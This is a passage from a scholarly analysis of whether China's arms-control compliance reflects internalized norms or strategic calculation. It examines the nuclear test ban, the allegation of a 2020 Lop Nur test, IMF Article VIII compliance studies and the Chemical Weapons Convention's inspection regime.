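If officials have internalized a norm, they think cheating is wrong, which makes it less attractive to them even when nobody knows about it. Let s be this reduction and subtract it from T. The condition becomes d^L ≥ (T − s − R)/(T − s − P). If s = 1, restraint survives a lag of ten periods, and if s = 2, the temptation disappears and the lag no longer matters. The two readings of China's record therefore differ over the size of s. Instrumental compliance means that s is zero or close to it, and full socialization means that s is large enough to outweigh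 what China could gain by cheating in secret.

The model does not account for inspectors who never find a violation, or who suspect one that did not happen. It also leaves out cases where the other members discover cheating and do nothing, as the United States sometimes did in the 1920s. The effective lag then runs until somebody responds. Chayes and Chayes rely mostly on openness because, they argue, likely discovery removes much of the reason to cheat. Downs and colleagues answer that discovery deters cheating only if a reaction follows.

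Oil tankers complied with pollution rules far more once violations were quicker to detect and carried a larger penalty. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged, but actual discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect. Inspectors could easily check for the tanks, and they could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the new rules made both changes at once, the case cannot show whether faster detection or the larger penalty mattered more.

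### Accounts of Chinese interests

Specialists on China had reached similar conclusions by studying what Chinese officials and analysts said and did. Christensen based his account of Chinese realpolitik on the views of government analysts. He found them suspicious of multilateral organizations, which many regarded as instruments of other powers, and he thought China joined such bodies mainly to avoid losing face and influence. He thought China was less calculating about Japan and Taiwan, but that this made it less accommodating. A later survey of Chinese writing on nuclear arms control, summarized in War on the Rocks, found that many strategists see American proposals as a trap to preserve American nuclear superiority. Their skepticism had grown over the preceding decade, whereas a simple theory of socialization through contact would predict that it would shrink.

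Samuel Kim, who studied China's behavior at the United Nations, described its approach as trying to maximize its rights and minimize its responsibilities. He characterized China's posture before 1971 as "system-transforming", as an article in the journal IDEES notes. He thought that China later worked within the system and became more cooperative because it benefited from membership. Banning Garrett and Bonnie Glaser, in *Chinese Perspectives on Nuclear Arms Control* (1995), gave more weight to learning. They found that Chinese officials judged arms control by a fairly narrow idea of national interest, in which the country's image mattered a great deal, but they saw some specialists beginning to think that agreements could make China itself safer.

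The fullest evidence on outside pressure concerns exports. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) draws on more than 70 interviews with Chinese and American officials and experts to study two decades of negotiations over nuclear and missile sales. The United States offered nuclear technology, satellite launches and better political relations, and it threatened or imposed sanctions. Medeiros finds that American diplomacy had no influence on China's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention, but he doubts that China would have limited its missile exports at all without American pressure. In 1997 China also agreed to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed it, because China's leaders wanted to stabilize relations with Washington.

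China made its missile export promises mainly to please or placate the United States, and it did not fully keep them. Chinese officials did not accept that there was an international norm against selling missiles. They interpreted their promises narrowly, exports to Pakistan and Iran continued, and the United States imposed sanctions four times between 1987 and 2001. Many in Beijing also came to see the promises as conditional on American conduct, especially arms sales to Taiwan. When the United States pressed ahead with missile defenses, China went back on some of its promises.

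China's nuclear exports followed a different course. Chinese officials gradually accepted that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous, and in 1997 and 1998 the government issued regulations to control nuclear exports. Medeiros concludes that acceptance of a norm is "fundamental" to lasting change and that pressure without it produces small and unreliable concessions. He restates this thesis in his later book, *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), where he credits American diplomacy with helping China to recognize the dangers of proliferation as well as to change its behavior.

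This comparison is the best evidence in the realist literature that norms matter, but the two industries also had different interests. The nuclear industry was small and centralized, and it wanted foreign reactor technology that good behavior would help it obtain. The aerospace companies were harder to control and kept earning money from missile sales. Restraint was therefore easier for China in the nuclear field, where its officials had accepted the norm, and a stricter realist could explain the whole difference without appealing to norms.

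In *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (2016), and at greater length in a 2018 book, Kastner, Pearson and Rector focus on bargaining power rather than beliefs. They argue that a rising power's conduct depends on what it could do without a given institution. They expect China to invest in an institution when its alternatives are poor. When its alternatives are good, they expect it to let the established powers carry the burden, unless those powers cannot succeed without China, in which case it can hold out for better terms. In the model above, a better alternative means a higher P. Raising P from 1 to 2 reduces the longest lag that restraint can survive from six periods to three, so a country that grows stronger may abandon a bargain that suited it when it was weak.

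Scholars explain China's 1992 accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in different ways. China's nuclear industry wanted to join, and the United States had tied nuclear trade to membership. Gallagher argues that the inducement of trade was not enough, and that Chinese leaders waited until the superpowers had begun to cut their arsenals and withdraw short-range weapons from Asia. Several developing countries had also joined in the 1980s, which weakened China's old complaint that the treaty discriminated against them. Medeiros likewise points to broad international support for the treaty and to China's new view of its own security. Kastner and colleagues do not deny that socialization occurs, but on their account it would be enough to explain the accession that China, as a recognized nuclear power, could enjoy the treaty's benefits while others did most of the work of upholding it.

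### Can interest explain everything?

All these accounts explain China's behavior by its interests, but they define those interests differently. Christensen includes face, Garrett and Glaser include image, and Medeiros includes good relations with Washington. Critics object that a concept this elastic can fit any outcome, since a realist can attribute signing a treaty to reputation and refusing one to security. Chayes and Chayes make this objection to realism in general. They argue that once realists count reputation and the value of other states' cooperation, no calculation can give a "nontautological answer" to whether a state kept a treaty only because it benefited from doing so. They regard the realist view and their own as starting assumptions that no general evidence could prove.

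Realists can meet this objection by stating, before looking at what China did, what weapons or income it stood to lose, what other governments had offered or threatened, and how soon those governments would have noticed cheating. If China then gave up weapons or income to keep a commitment after the rewards had ended and while cheating was easy to hide, the instrumental reading would have failed in that case. Few of the accounts above meet this standard, because most work backward from decisions China had already made.

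The estimates would also have to reflect what Chinese planners themselves consider a burden. Gallagher writes that Chinese strategists have traditionally thought a small force able to retaliate was enough, and have cared more about pledges on the use of nuclear weapons than about matching American numbers. A cap on warheads that an American planner would consider painful might have seemed a light burden in Beijing in 1996, but could become a very heavy one if Chinese planners later decided that they needed a larger force. Gallagher calls the choice between national interest and a distinctive strategic culture a "false dichotomy" because officials can only pursue interests as they understand them. Under the socialization reading, s must likewise be estimated before the event, because anyone who can choose its size afterward can explain every treaty that China has kept or broken.

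## How to tell an internalized norm from strategic compliance

The socialization and instrumental readings correspond to two wider schools of thought on why states obey international rules, which Checkel, in *Why Comply?*, calls constructivist and rationalist. Both predict compliance when a rule is useful, well monitored and requires little sacrifice.

An observation therefore helps distinguish the two readings only to the extent that its probability differs between them. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds, and China complies with a ban that demands little of it. If the probability of compliance was 95 percent under socialization and 90 percent under instrumental compliance, the odds barely move, from 1:1 to about 1.06:1. If the ban instead requires a real sacrifice and violations are easy to hide, the probabilities might be 80 and 20 percent. Compliance would then move the odds to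 4:1 in favor of socialization, and a violation would move them to 1:4. These numbers are invented, but they show why decades of compliance with undemanding treaties can be weaker evidence than one decision made under temptation.

### Six tests

| Test | If officials have internalized the norm | If compliance is instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of compliance rises | They bear the cost, or openly ask the other parties to amend the rule | They seek exemptions, stretch the text or leave once the cost exceeds the benefit |
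| Nobody can observe | They act in secret as they do in public | They cheat where cheating pays and discovery is unlikely |
| The state grows stronger | Its commitments last, and may deepen with longer participation | It drops or renegotiates limits that it accepted when weak |
| Private and public argument | Officials appeal to the rule at home too, or nobody thinks of breaking it | They discuss cost, detection and foreign reactions at home, and principle abroad |
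| Domestic law and agencies | The government enforces the rule against its own firms and forces without foreign pressure | Enforcement is weak, or varies with foreign pressure |
| Others break the rule | The state criticizes friends as well as rivals, and keeps the rule itself | It excuses its friends, or treats the violation as permission |

All six tests can mislead. A rise in the burden of compliance is informative only if it outweighs what the state gets from the treaty. A government that abandons a rule in a desperate war may still have sincerely valued it before.

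Behavior that other governments can't observe is the hardest to test, because it is usually hidden from scholars too. Evidence may come years later from defectors, archives or better sensors. One proven violation counts heavily against an internalized norm, but a lack of proven violations shows little.

China's growing strength is an especially useful test because the country has become far richer and better armed while spending more years in international institutions, so the two readings make opposite predictions about its behavior.

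Records of internal arguments are hard to get from Beijing and hard to interpret. An official who believes in a rule may still defend it to skeptical colleagues by listing its practical benefits, as a diplomat might when addressing the army. A government may also create new laws and offices without believing in the rule, either to copy other states or because a foreign government made them a condition of trade. Better evidence would be a real loss that the government accepted, such as blocking a profitable export or opening a military site to inspectors.

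A state that responds in kind when another state breaks the rule may be enforcing the rule, so retaliation alone does not prove cynicism. How a government treats a friend's violation is more revealing, because it can condemn a rival without giving anything up.

### Measuring a treaty's effect: Article VIII

Scholars' most rigorous attempts to separate the effects of commitment from those of prior intention concern currency rules rather than weapons. Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) obliges member governments to let people obtain foreign currency for imports, interest and other current payments. They can put off accepting this obligation for decades, but can't withdraw once they have accepted it. The IMF rarely punishes violations, and it publishes annual data on which members restrict payments.

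In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) studied 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. After controlling for economic conditions, she estimated that a country had an 87 percent chance of restricting payments if it had not accepted Article VIII, and a 69 percent chance if it had. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country had last imposed restrictions, and it had almost disappeared by the sixth year. Simmons concluded that governments complied to protect their reputation with investors.

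Her results include a version of the sixth test. Governments that had accepted Article VIII were much more likely to break it when their neighbors restricted payments too. Simmons reasoned that investors are unlikely to punish one offender among many, and may take widespread violations as a sign of an emergency. Governments that thought restrictions were wrong would have had less reason to follow their neighbors. China is among 46 recent signatories in her data that still had restrictions, but she did not check whether the IMF had approved those restrictions.

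Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that Simmons had overestimated the treaty's effect. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug, so a difference in health afterward may reflect who chose it. Many governments were already behaving like signatories before they signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, starting about four years before they accepted Article VIII.

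Simmons had controlled for measurable differences such as growth and trade, but not for unmeasured ones such as leaders' commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, one to predict which governments would sign and one each to predict restrictions among signatories and non-signatories. She allowed the unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on later restrictions. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that made governments more likely to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. With this correction, the treaty reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screens governments, because the effort needed to qualify keeps out those that would not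 comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that expects to sign may change its policy early, in which case its good behavior beforehand is partly an effect of the treaty. They also found that von Stein had changed several features of the original model at once, including how it handled time. When they kept her other changes but removed the correction for hidden factors, the estimated effect rose from about 13 points to 16, far short of 27. Most of the disagreement therefore came from other modeling choices.

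Simmons and Hopkins then paired new signatories with non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and had similar economies. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 43 points. Simmons and Hopkins conceded that matching assumes there are no hidden differences of the kind that concerned von Stein.

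The exchange leaves the size of the effect in doubt. All three estimates show some constraint soon after a country opens up, but none identifies a motive. If Simmons is right, governments comply because they fear losing investors' trust, which is instrumental compliance. Von Stein's hidden factor could be conviction. She imagines leaders who "convert" to the IMF's economic views, change their policies and sign four years later. In that case, socialization before the signature would explain the selection. This could also be true of China, whose diplomats had worked in Geneva for 16 years before they signed the test ban. Proof that China already meant to comply would therefore not show whether it had internalized the norm, unless we also knew where that intention came from.

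The statistical methods also need data from many countries, so they can't be used on China alone. But a case study of China can still follow von Stein's advice to examine behavior well before signature as well as after it, and to ask what drove the decision to sign.

### Playing a role and being trapped by one's words

Researchers studying European institutions looked more closely at motives. Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, introduced a project on three ways an institution might lead officials to adopt new roles or interests: strategic calculation, role playing and "normative suasion", his term for persuasion about what is right. Checkel (2013) later explained in *Socialization and Organized Political Violence* that the project separated two depths of socialization. In Type I, officials learn what others expect of someone in their position and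 behave accordingly, whether or not they agree. In Type II, they accept the group's norms as right and may adopt its interests or identity.

Type I is easily mistaken for conviction. An official who plays a role no longer calculates the benefit of each decision, so they may keep complying when incentives change slightly. But they have not accepted the rule as right, and a new post or new instructions may change their behavior. Type II, in which the official does accept the rule as right, should last longer. Checkel suggests that people who have internalized a norm will often explain it in interviews as the way things are done. If so, an official's surprise at being asked why the country does not cheat is stronger evidence of internalization than a polished speech about principle.

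Checkel also warns that much of this research ignores self-selection. Studies of armies credited military service with values that recruits had held before they enlisted. Likewise, China's Foreign Ministry may have chosen people for Geneva who already favored cooperation. More contact also does not reliably make people identify more with a group, although laboratory experiments had suggested that it does.

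Governments sometimes comply with a norm because they can no longer argue against it. Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* examines why the European Union agreed to admit former communist countries when most members had reasons to resist. In the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany, out of twelve members, wanted an early and firm commitment. Poorer members feared competition for farm subsidies and regional aid. The applicants had little bargaining power because the Union accounted for roughly 40 to 65 percent of most applicants' trade, while the applicants accounted for no more than about 5 percent of Union members' external trade.

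The applicants and their supporters reminded the reluctant members that Western European governments had for decades justified integration as a project for all of Europe's liberal democracies. The reluctant members would have lost credibility if they had openly rejected new democracies. They accepted enlargement in principle in 1993, and negotiations with five Central and Eastern European countries began in 1998. Schimmelfennig calls the strategic use of such arguments "rhetorical action". In his account, it silenced the reluctant members without persuading them or changing their interests.

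This kind of trap requires a fairly clear standard, earlier statements by the speaker supporting it and a group in which the speaker wants to remain credible. A government can try to escape by reinterpreting the standard, denying that it applies or appealing to a competing principle. Schimmelfennig acknowledges that he has no direct evidence of what the opponents thought, and that often his main sign that they were silenced is that they didn't object. Still, his argument limits what the fourth test can predict. If officials argue differently in private than in public, that shows they are not convinced, but they may keep the rule anyway if breaking it would expose them as hypocrites to people whose opinion they value.

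### Compliance for the sake of status

Status is the hardest motive to classify. Johnston counts social influence as socialization, but a government can seek a group's praise without believing that the group's rule is right. If its leaders stop caring what that group thinks, or find another group that admires them for different behavior, they lose their reason to comply. Schimmelfennig similarly writes that social influence doesn't fit neatly into either rationalism or constructivism.

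Johnston's landmine case therefore counts as instrumental compliance if status is a benefit like money, security and power, and as socialization if it isn't. It is clearer to treat status as a third explanation and to reserve "instrumental" for compliance that serves material interests, including seeking a good reputation to gain investment or trade.

Status-seeking also leaves a different pattern across the tests. A government that wants approval may give up real military advantage, as a government that believed in the rule would, but it has little reason to keep the rule where nobody will find out. Its behavior should depend on who is watching. Beijing should respond more to developing countries it claims to represent than to a rival whose criticism it expects, unless the rival can also impose sanctions. As China grows stronger, it may care more about recognition as a responsible power,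 or it may feel able to do without it.

The motives can also coexist. Diplomats may believe in a rule while the army follows it under orders and the top leadership values the prestige. The motives of the people who make the final decision matter most for predicting what a government will do under pressure.

### What each explanation expects of China

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best test of how China behaves when unobserved, because it has no inspectors. The nuclear buildup shows how growing strength affects China's behavior, and the test ban shows how China responds when restraint becomes more burdensome and how it reacts to other countries' conduct. In cyberspace and outer space, where China proposes its own rules, we can check whether those rules would also restrict China.

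| Case | Internalized norm | Status | Instrumental compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | China does not test even when new warheads would benefit or another power tests first, and it ratifies without waiting for the United States | It avoids any test that others would detect, and ratifies if staying out becomes embarrassing | It refrains while it can manage without tests or would be caught, leaves ratification until the United States moves, and prepares to resume |
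| Chemical Weapons Convention | It declares its past programs fully, enforces export controls at a loss and criticizes friends that use chemical weapons | It hosts inspections and publicizes its record, but avoids isolation more than it defends the rule | It gives up weapons of little use to a nuclear power, guards against intrusive inspection and shields its partners |
| Biological Weapons Convention | It keeps no offensive program although it could hide one, and accepts inspection of its own laboratories | It files reports and endorses verification in public, while secret work depends on other motives | It keeps options open where detection is unlikely, and supports verification only if others will block it or bear most of the burden |
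| Nuclear buildup and three-way limits | A stronger China keeps its force small, or explains any growth and negotiates limits | It keeps well-known pledges such as no first use, and makes gestures when developing countries complain | Its force grows as threats and resources grow, and it refuses caps until they would restrict its rivals at least as much |
| Cyberspace and outer space | It proposes verifiable rules that restrict its own programs, and follows them | It seeks authorship of popular rules and wide support for them | It proposes rules against its rivals' strengths and leaves its own programs free |
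| Commitments on AI | It restricts its leading developers at real cost, without foreign pressure or reward | It hosts meetings and signs declarations that win approval | It accepts limits that cost its developers little, or that bring access to technology or restraint by its rivals |

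## The nuclear test ban

Johnston counts the test ban among his best evidence that China accepted a real military sacrifice out of concern for its image. Realists reply that China signed only after its laboratories had finished the warhead designs they needed. The United States has accused China of secretly testing in 2020, which complicates both arguments.

### The negotiations, 1994 to 1996

When the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a test ban treaty in January 1994, China was the only recognized nuclear power still testing. It exploded six more devices before the talks ended, including one on 15 May 1995, four days after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely. Their agreement included a commitment to conclude a test ban by 1996 (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026).

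China wanted the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, arguing that a developing country should not give up a technology that might be used to dig canals or release oil. Others objected that a peaceful explosion could double as a weapons test. China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, dropped the demand on 6 June 1996. The treaty bans peaceful explosions. Members can reconsider the ban ten years after the treaty enters into force, but a single objection is enough to keep it.

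China's fear of spying made verification harder to settle. China wanted only data from the treaty's own monitoring network to count as grounds for an inspection, which would have excluded information from American satellites and agents. It also proposed adding satellites to the network so that every member would see the same evidence, but dropped that proposal. The final text allows a government to use its own technical intelligence if it was gathered lawfully, which is generally taken to exclude espionage.

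The negotiators also had to decide how inspections would be approved. The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council voted to stop them. China wanted two-thirds of the council, or 34 members, to approve each one. In early August 1996 American and Chinese negotiators agreed that an inspection would need 30 votes in favor.

China had more success on entry into force. Along with Russia and Britain, it insisted that the treaty take effect only after every country with significant nuclear technology had ratified it, including India, Pakistan and Israel. This demand became the 44-state rule, which gave each of the 44 states a veto.

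China tested on 8 June 1996, announced it would test once more, and carried out that last test on 29 July. Its moratorium began the next day. In August India used the consensus rule in Geneva to block the treaty, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. China voted in favor and signed on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature.

### What China gave up

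Johnston's case rests on how few nuclear tests China had conducted. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, puts China's total at 45, compared with 1,054 for the United States and 715 for the Soviet Union. China also used cruder instruments, so it learned less from each explosion. Under a test ban, weapons scientists rely on computer simulations checked against data from old tests. The treaty therefore favored the country with the most data, and China's weapons scientists had good reason to dislike it.

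Johnston found no reward or threat large enough to explain why China's government overruled the treaty's domestic opponents. Japan suspended grant aid to punish China for testing but left its much larger loans in place. In Johnston's account, Chinese officials felt that nearly every other government wanted the treaty and that a responsible major power couldn't be seen blocking it. India's veto strengthens this argument, because China could have let the treaty fail in Geneva and India would have taken the blame.

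Realists answer that China had spent a decade preparing for a ban. In 1986 Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, two of its leading bomb designers, urged the government to speed up testing before the superpowers agreed to stop. They reasoned that the superpowers had already perfected their designs and could stop testing without falling behind, while China could not. Much of the testing that followed went into smaller warheads for mobile missiles. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, concludes that even the present expansion, which has more than doubled the arsenal since 2019, draws on designs completed before testing stopped. The timing of China's concessions also fits the realist reading. Sha gave up peaceful explosions two days before the second-to-last test, and the deal on inspections followed the last one.

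Zhang's finding shows that the ban did not limit the size of China's arsenal, since a state can build more warheads of a proven design without testing them, but it did make new designs harder to develop. Even tests of between 100 tons and one kiloton of TNT equivalent can help improve weapon designs and prove compact warheads, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences summarized in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). The US Defense Department thinks China probably wants weapons with yields below 10 kilotons for a regional war. SWP adds that experts largely agree China would gain more than any other country if everyone resumed full testing.

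If they are right, a government that cared only about the quality of its warheads would welcome the collapse of the moratorium. China instead keeps urging the other nuclear powers to uphold it. A realist can answer that a new round of testing would also improve American and Indian weapons and alarm China's neighbors. Even so, the ban required a real sacrifice from China in 1996, though the warhead designs it already had made that sacrifice bearable and postponed most of it. The sacrifice supports Johnston's view that image mattered, but does not show that Chinese leaders had come to think testing was wrong.

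### Conduct since signature

The Chinese government had submitted the treaty to the National People's Congress by 2000, but the legislature has never approved it. In *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*, China's disarmament ambassador said that China had "actively promoted domestic preparatory work" for carrying out the treaty (Shen, 2026). The delay of nearly 30 years fits the instrumental prediction that China would wait for the United States, which has not ratified the treaty either. On the other hand, China did not openly resume testing after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, or after any of North Korea's six tests.

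China's handling of its monitoring stations reveals less than it first appeared to. In 2020 the US State Department accused China of blocking data from stations in the treaty's network. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) reports a more ordinary explanation from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the Vienna body that runs the network. Data from China's certified stations stopped in 2018, after certification ended, while the CTBTO and the Chinese operators negotiated new contracts. All five stations were transmitting again by August 2019.

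The activity at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang, is harder to dismiss. Satellite images show new tunnels and tall rigs for drilling shafts. *Can it Be An Earthquake* (Stone, 2026) quotes Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst who thinks two recent shafts are "most likely" for tests that produce a nuclear yield. SWP notes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian sites, and laboratories also use tunnels for permitted experiments. But China declined an American invitation to observe the Nevada site. *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports an American complaint that China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its Nevada site.

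### The alleged test of June 2020

In Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had expired the day before. DiNanno said the Chinese army had hidden its tests because it knew they broke China's commitments. Washington had voiced suspicions since 2019 but had never directly accused China of a violation. The State Department's annual compliance report did not mention Chinese testing as recently as April 2025, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

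DiNanno said China had used *decoupling*, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy passes into the rock as seismic waves. The National Academies report found that this could make an explosion in salt look up to 70 times smaller, and one in hard rock 20 to 40 times smaller. China's known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. American officials estimate the explosion's yield at 10 tons from the seismic signal alone. If it was fully decoupled in hard rock, the true yield would have been 200 to 400 tons.

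On 23 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented declassified details of the alleged Chinese test. A monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which Yeaw called a "probable explosion" because its signal resembled those of past explosions more than those of earthquakes. He said it looked like a single blast, whereas mines usually fire a series of charges. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw had earlier declined to tell the network whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings.

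The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. After Yeaw gave a time, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 universal time. It could not determine their cause because they were far below about 500 tons, the smallest nuclear explosion its network can identify.

The location is also uncertain. SWP places the source beneath the test site and suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the blast. But JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute, notes that the CTBTO's coordinates are well over 100 kilometers from the site. The coordinates also put the two events roughly 60 kilometers apart. If they are accurate, the events could not have been a blast and a collapse in the same cavity, but location estimates for such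 faint signals can be far off.

Independent seismologists have not settled the question. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear explosions, found a signal from the Lop Nur region at the stated time. Its pattern could indicate an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when only one station records it well. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) did not have the exact time of the alleged test, and searched three days of network data for weak signals resembling those of known events in the region. The search produced 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, and their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry. Kitov identified none as a nuclear test, but an analyst would still have to review the computer-generated list.

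Satellite images also do little to show whether China conducted the alleged test. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnels from March 2020 and three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. China could have used another part of the site or left no visible trace.

China denies the allegations. Shen said it had never violated the treaty and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. An ambassador in Vienna cited the CTBTO's first statement in China's defense. But Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that the denial did not address the seismic events, and SWP finds that China has not explained them convincingly.

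The two governments have also discussed the matter privately. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the talks in September 2026. It reported that officials had met on the sidelines of gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026). CNN later reported that the United States had raised mutual visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to each other's weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied to the Arms Control Association that they had made that offer (*Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026). Neither government has announced an agreed visit.

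### The zero-yield dispute

The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. Weapons scientists often use conventional explosives to compress plutonium and study how it behaves. In a *subcritical* experiment, any chain reaction dies out because each splitting atom causes, on average, less than one other to split. In a *supercritical* experiment, the reaction sustains itself and grows. The zero-yield standard allows subcritical experiments but prohibits supercritical ones, however little energy they release. The United States has carried out 34 subcritical experiments since 1992.

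Specialists disagree about how firmly the nuclear powers share the zero-yield standard. Rodgers and Bermudez write that no international agreement defines a nuclear test and that the boundary is technically hard to draw. The State Department's 2020 compliance report referred to the "U.S. 'zero-yield' standard", which could imply that other countries have a different one. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argues in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five recognized nuclear powers understand the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. Even Yeaw, who considers the treaty unverifiable, acknowledged in October 2026 that the five had agreed on this during the negotiations.

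The definition would matter if China had released energy equal to a few kilograms of TNT, because China could then say it had understood the rule differently. The case would resemble the ambiguous violations that Chayes and Chayes describe. A deliberate nuclear explosion of 10 tons, let alone 200, would break the ban under any definition the five have discussed in public.

### What each reading would have to concede

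If China deliberately tested in 2020, defenders of the socialization reading would have to concede that the people who run its weapons program never accepted the norm against testing. By DiNanno's account, the army knew the rule and hid its violation, as officials do when they have learned a norm without accepting it. Defenders could still argue that China is restrained by concern for its status, since a test does not harm its image while it stays secret. But they would then be admitting that the habits China formed in Geneva restrain it only when others are watching.

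Realists would have less to revise, but they could no longer say that China gave up almost nothing under the ban after 1996. A government with all the designs it needed would have had little reason to risk its reputation for more data. Zhang's finding would still explain the growth of the arsenal, but not the test. The detection lag would support the realist model, because more than five and a half years passed between the alleged explosion and the public accusation.

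An accident would be harder to interpret. Rodgers and Bermudez mention a 1957 American safety experiment that unexpectedly released the energy of 500 tons of TNT. A similar accident at Lop Nur would reveal little about China's motives, unless its scientists had prepared a cavity to conceal the result.

If the allegation is false, realists would have to explain why China did not test below the network's threshold, even as its rivalry with the United States worsened. They could say that the test data were not worth the risk of detection, particularly since experts at an American weapons laboratory think seismologists can detect explosions of a few tons at known test sites. Defenders of socialization would have to admit that China, though innocent, refused the nearby stations that might have helped to clear it. Its officials may object to testing without accepting that outsiders should be able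 to check whether China tests. Clearing China of this one test would also not establish whether it tested in other years.

Inspectors who visited Lop Nur now would probably learn little about what happened there in June 2020. Regular visits would be more useful, because they would make it harder for China to test in secret in the future. If China accepted such visits without payment or pressure, and without equal access to the Nevada test site, realists would find that hard to explain.

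## The Chemical Weapons Convention

The dispute over Lop Nur continues partly because no outsider can inspect the site. Chinese chemical plants are more open, and foreign inspectors visit them about 33 times a year. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention for its 193 members. No other treaty China has joined gives outsiders as much access.

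### How members check on each other

The convention bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon. A factory may therefore use phosgene to make plastics but not to fill artillery shells, so verification has to cover civilian industry.

Within 30 days of joining the convention, a government must declare any chemical weapons on its territory, including those that another country left there, and any facility that has produced chemical weapons since 1946. Every year, it must also report what its chemical plants did in the past year and what it expects them to do in the next. The rules are stricter for chemicals that are closer to being usable weapons.

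| Category | Examples | What a member declares | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Facilities that make more than small laboratory amounts for research, medicine or protection; a country may hold one tonne in total | Regular visits under an agreement for each facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | Sites that make, process or use more than a set amount, one tonne a year for most precursors | 48 hours' notice, up to 96 hours on site |
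| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year | 120 hours' notice, up to 24 hours on site |
| Other plants | Many ordinary organic chemicals | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year, or less for some riskier compounds | Same as Schedule 3 |

The OPCW can order a routine inspection without suspecting a violation. At the plant, managers brief the inspectors, who tour the production lines, compare the company's records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can also take samples. Before leaving, they show the government their preliminary findings. A country receives at most 20 inspections a year in the last two categories combined, however many plants it has.

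A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, by sending the OPCW the location and its reasons for concern. The 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to block the request as frivolous or abusive, which takes a three-quarters majority. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It cannot refuse the inspection, but it can cover equipment, lock away papers or limit which rooms the team enters, as long as it tries to answer the suspicion in some other way. It can also keep the team outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after landing. By the mid-2020s no government had ever requested a challenge inspection.

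China accepted this rule when it signed the convention in January 1993. About three years later, in the test ban talks, it resisted even a weaker version for nuclear sites.

### China's declarations and inspections

China ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before it took effect. China declared a few former production facilities and no remaining stockpile, and the OPCW later confirmed that the facilities could no longer make weapons. In the 2000s American officials doubted that China had declared its whole past program.

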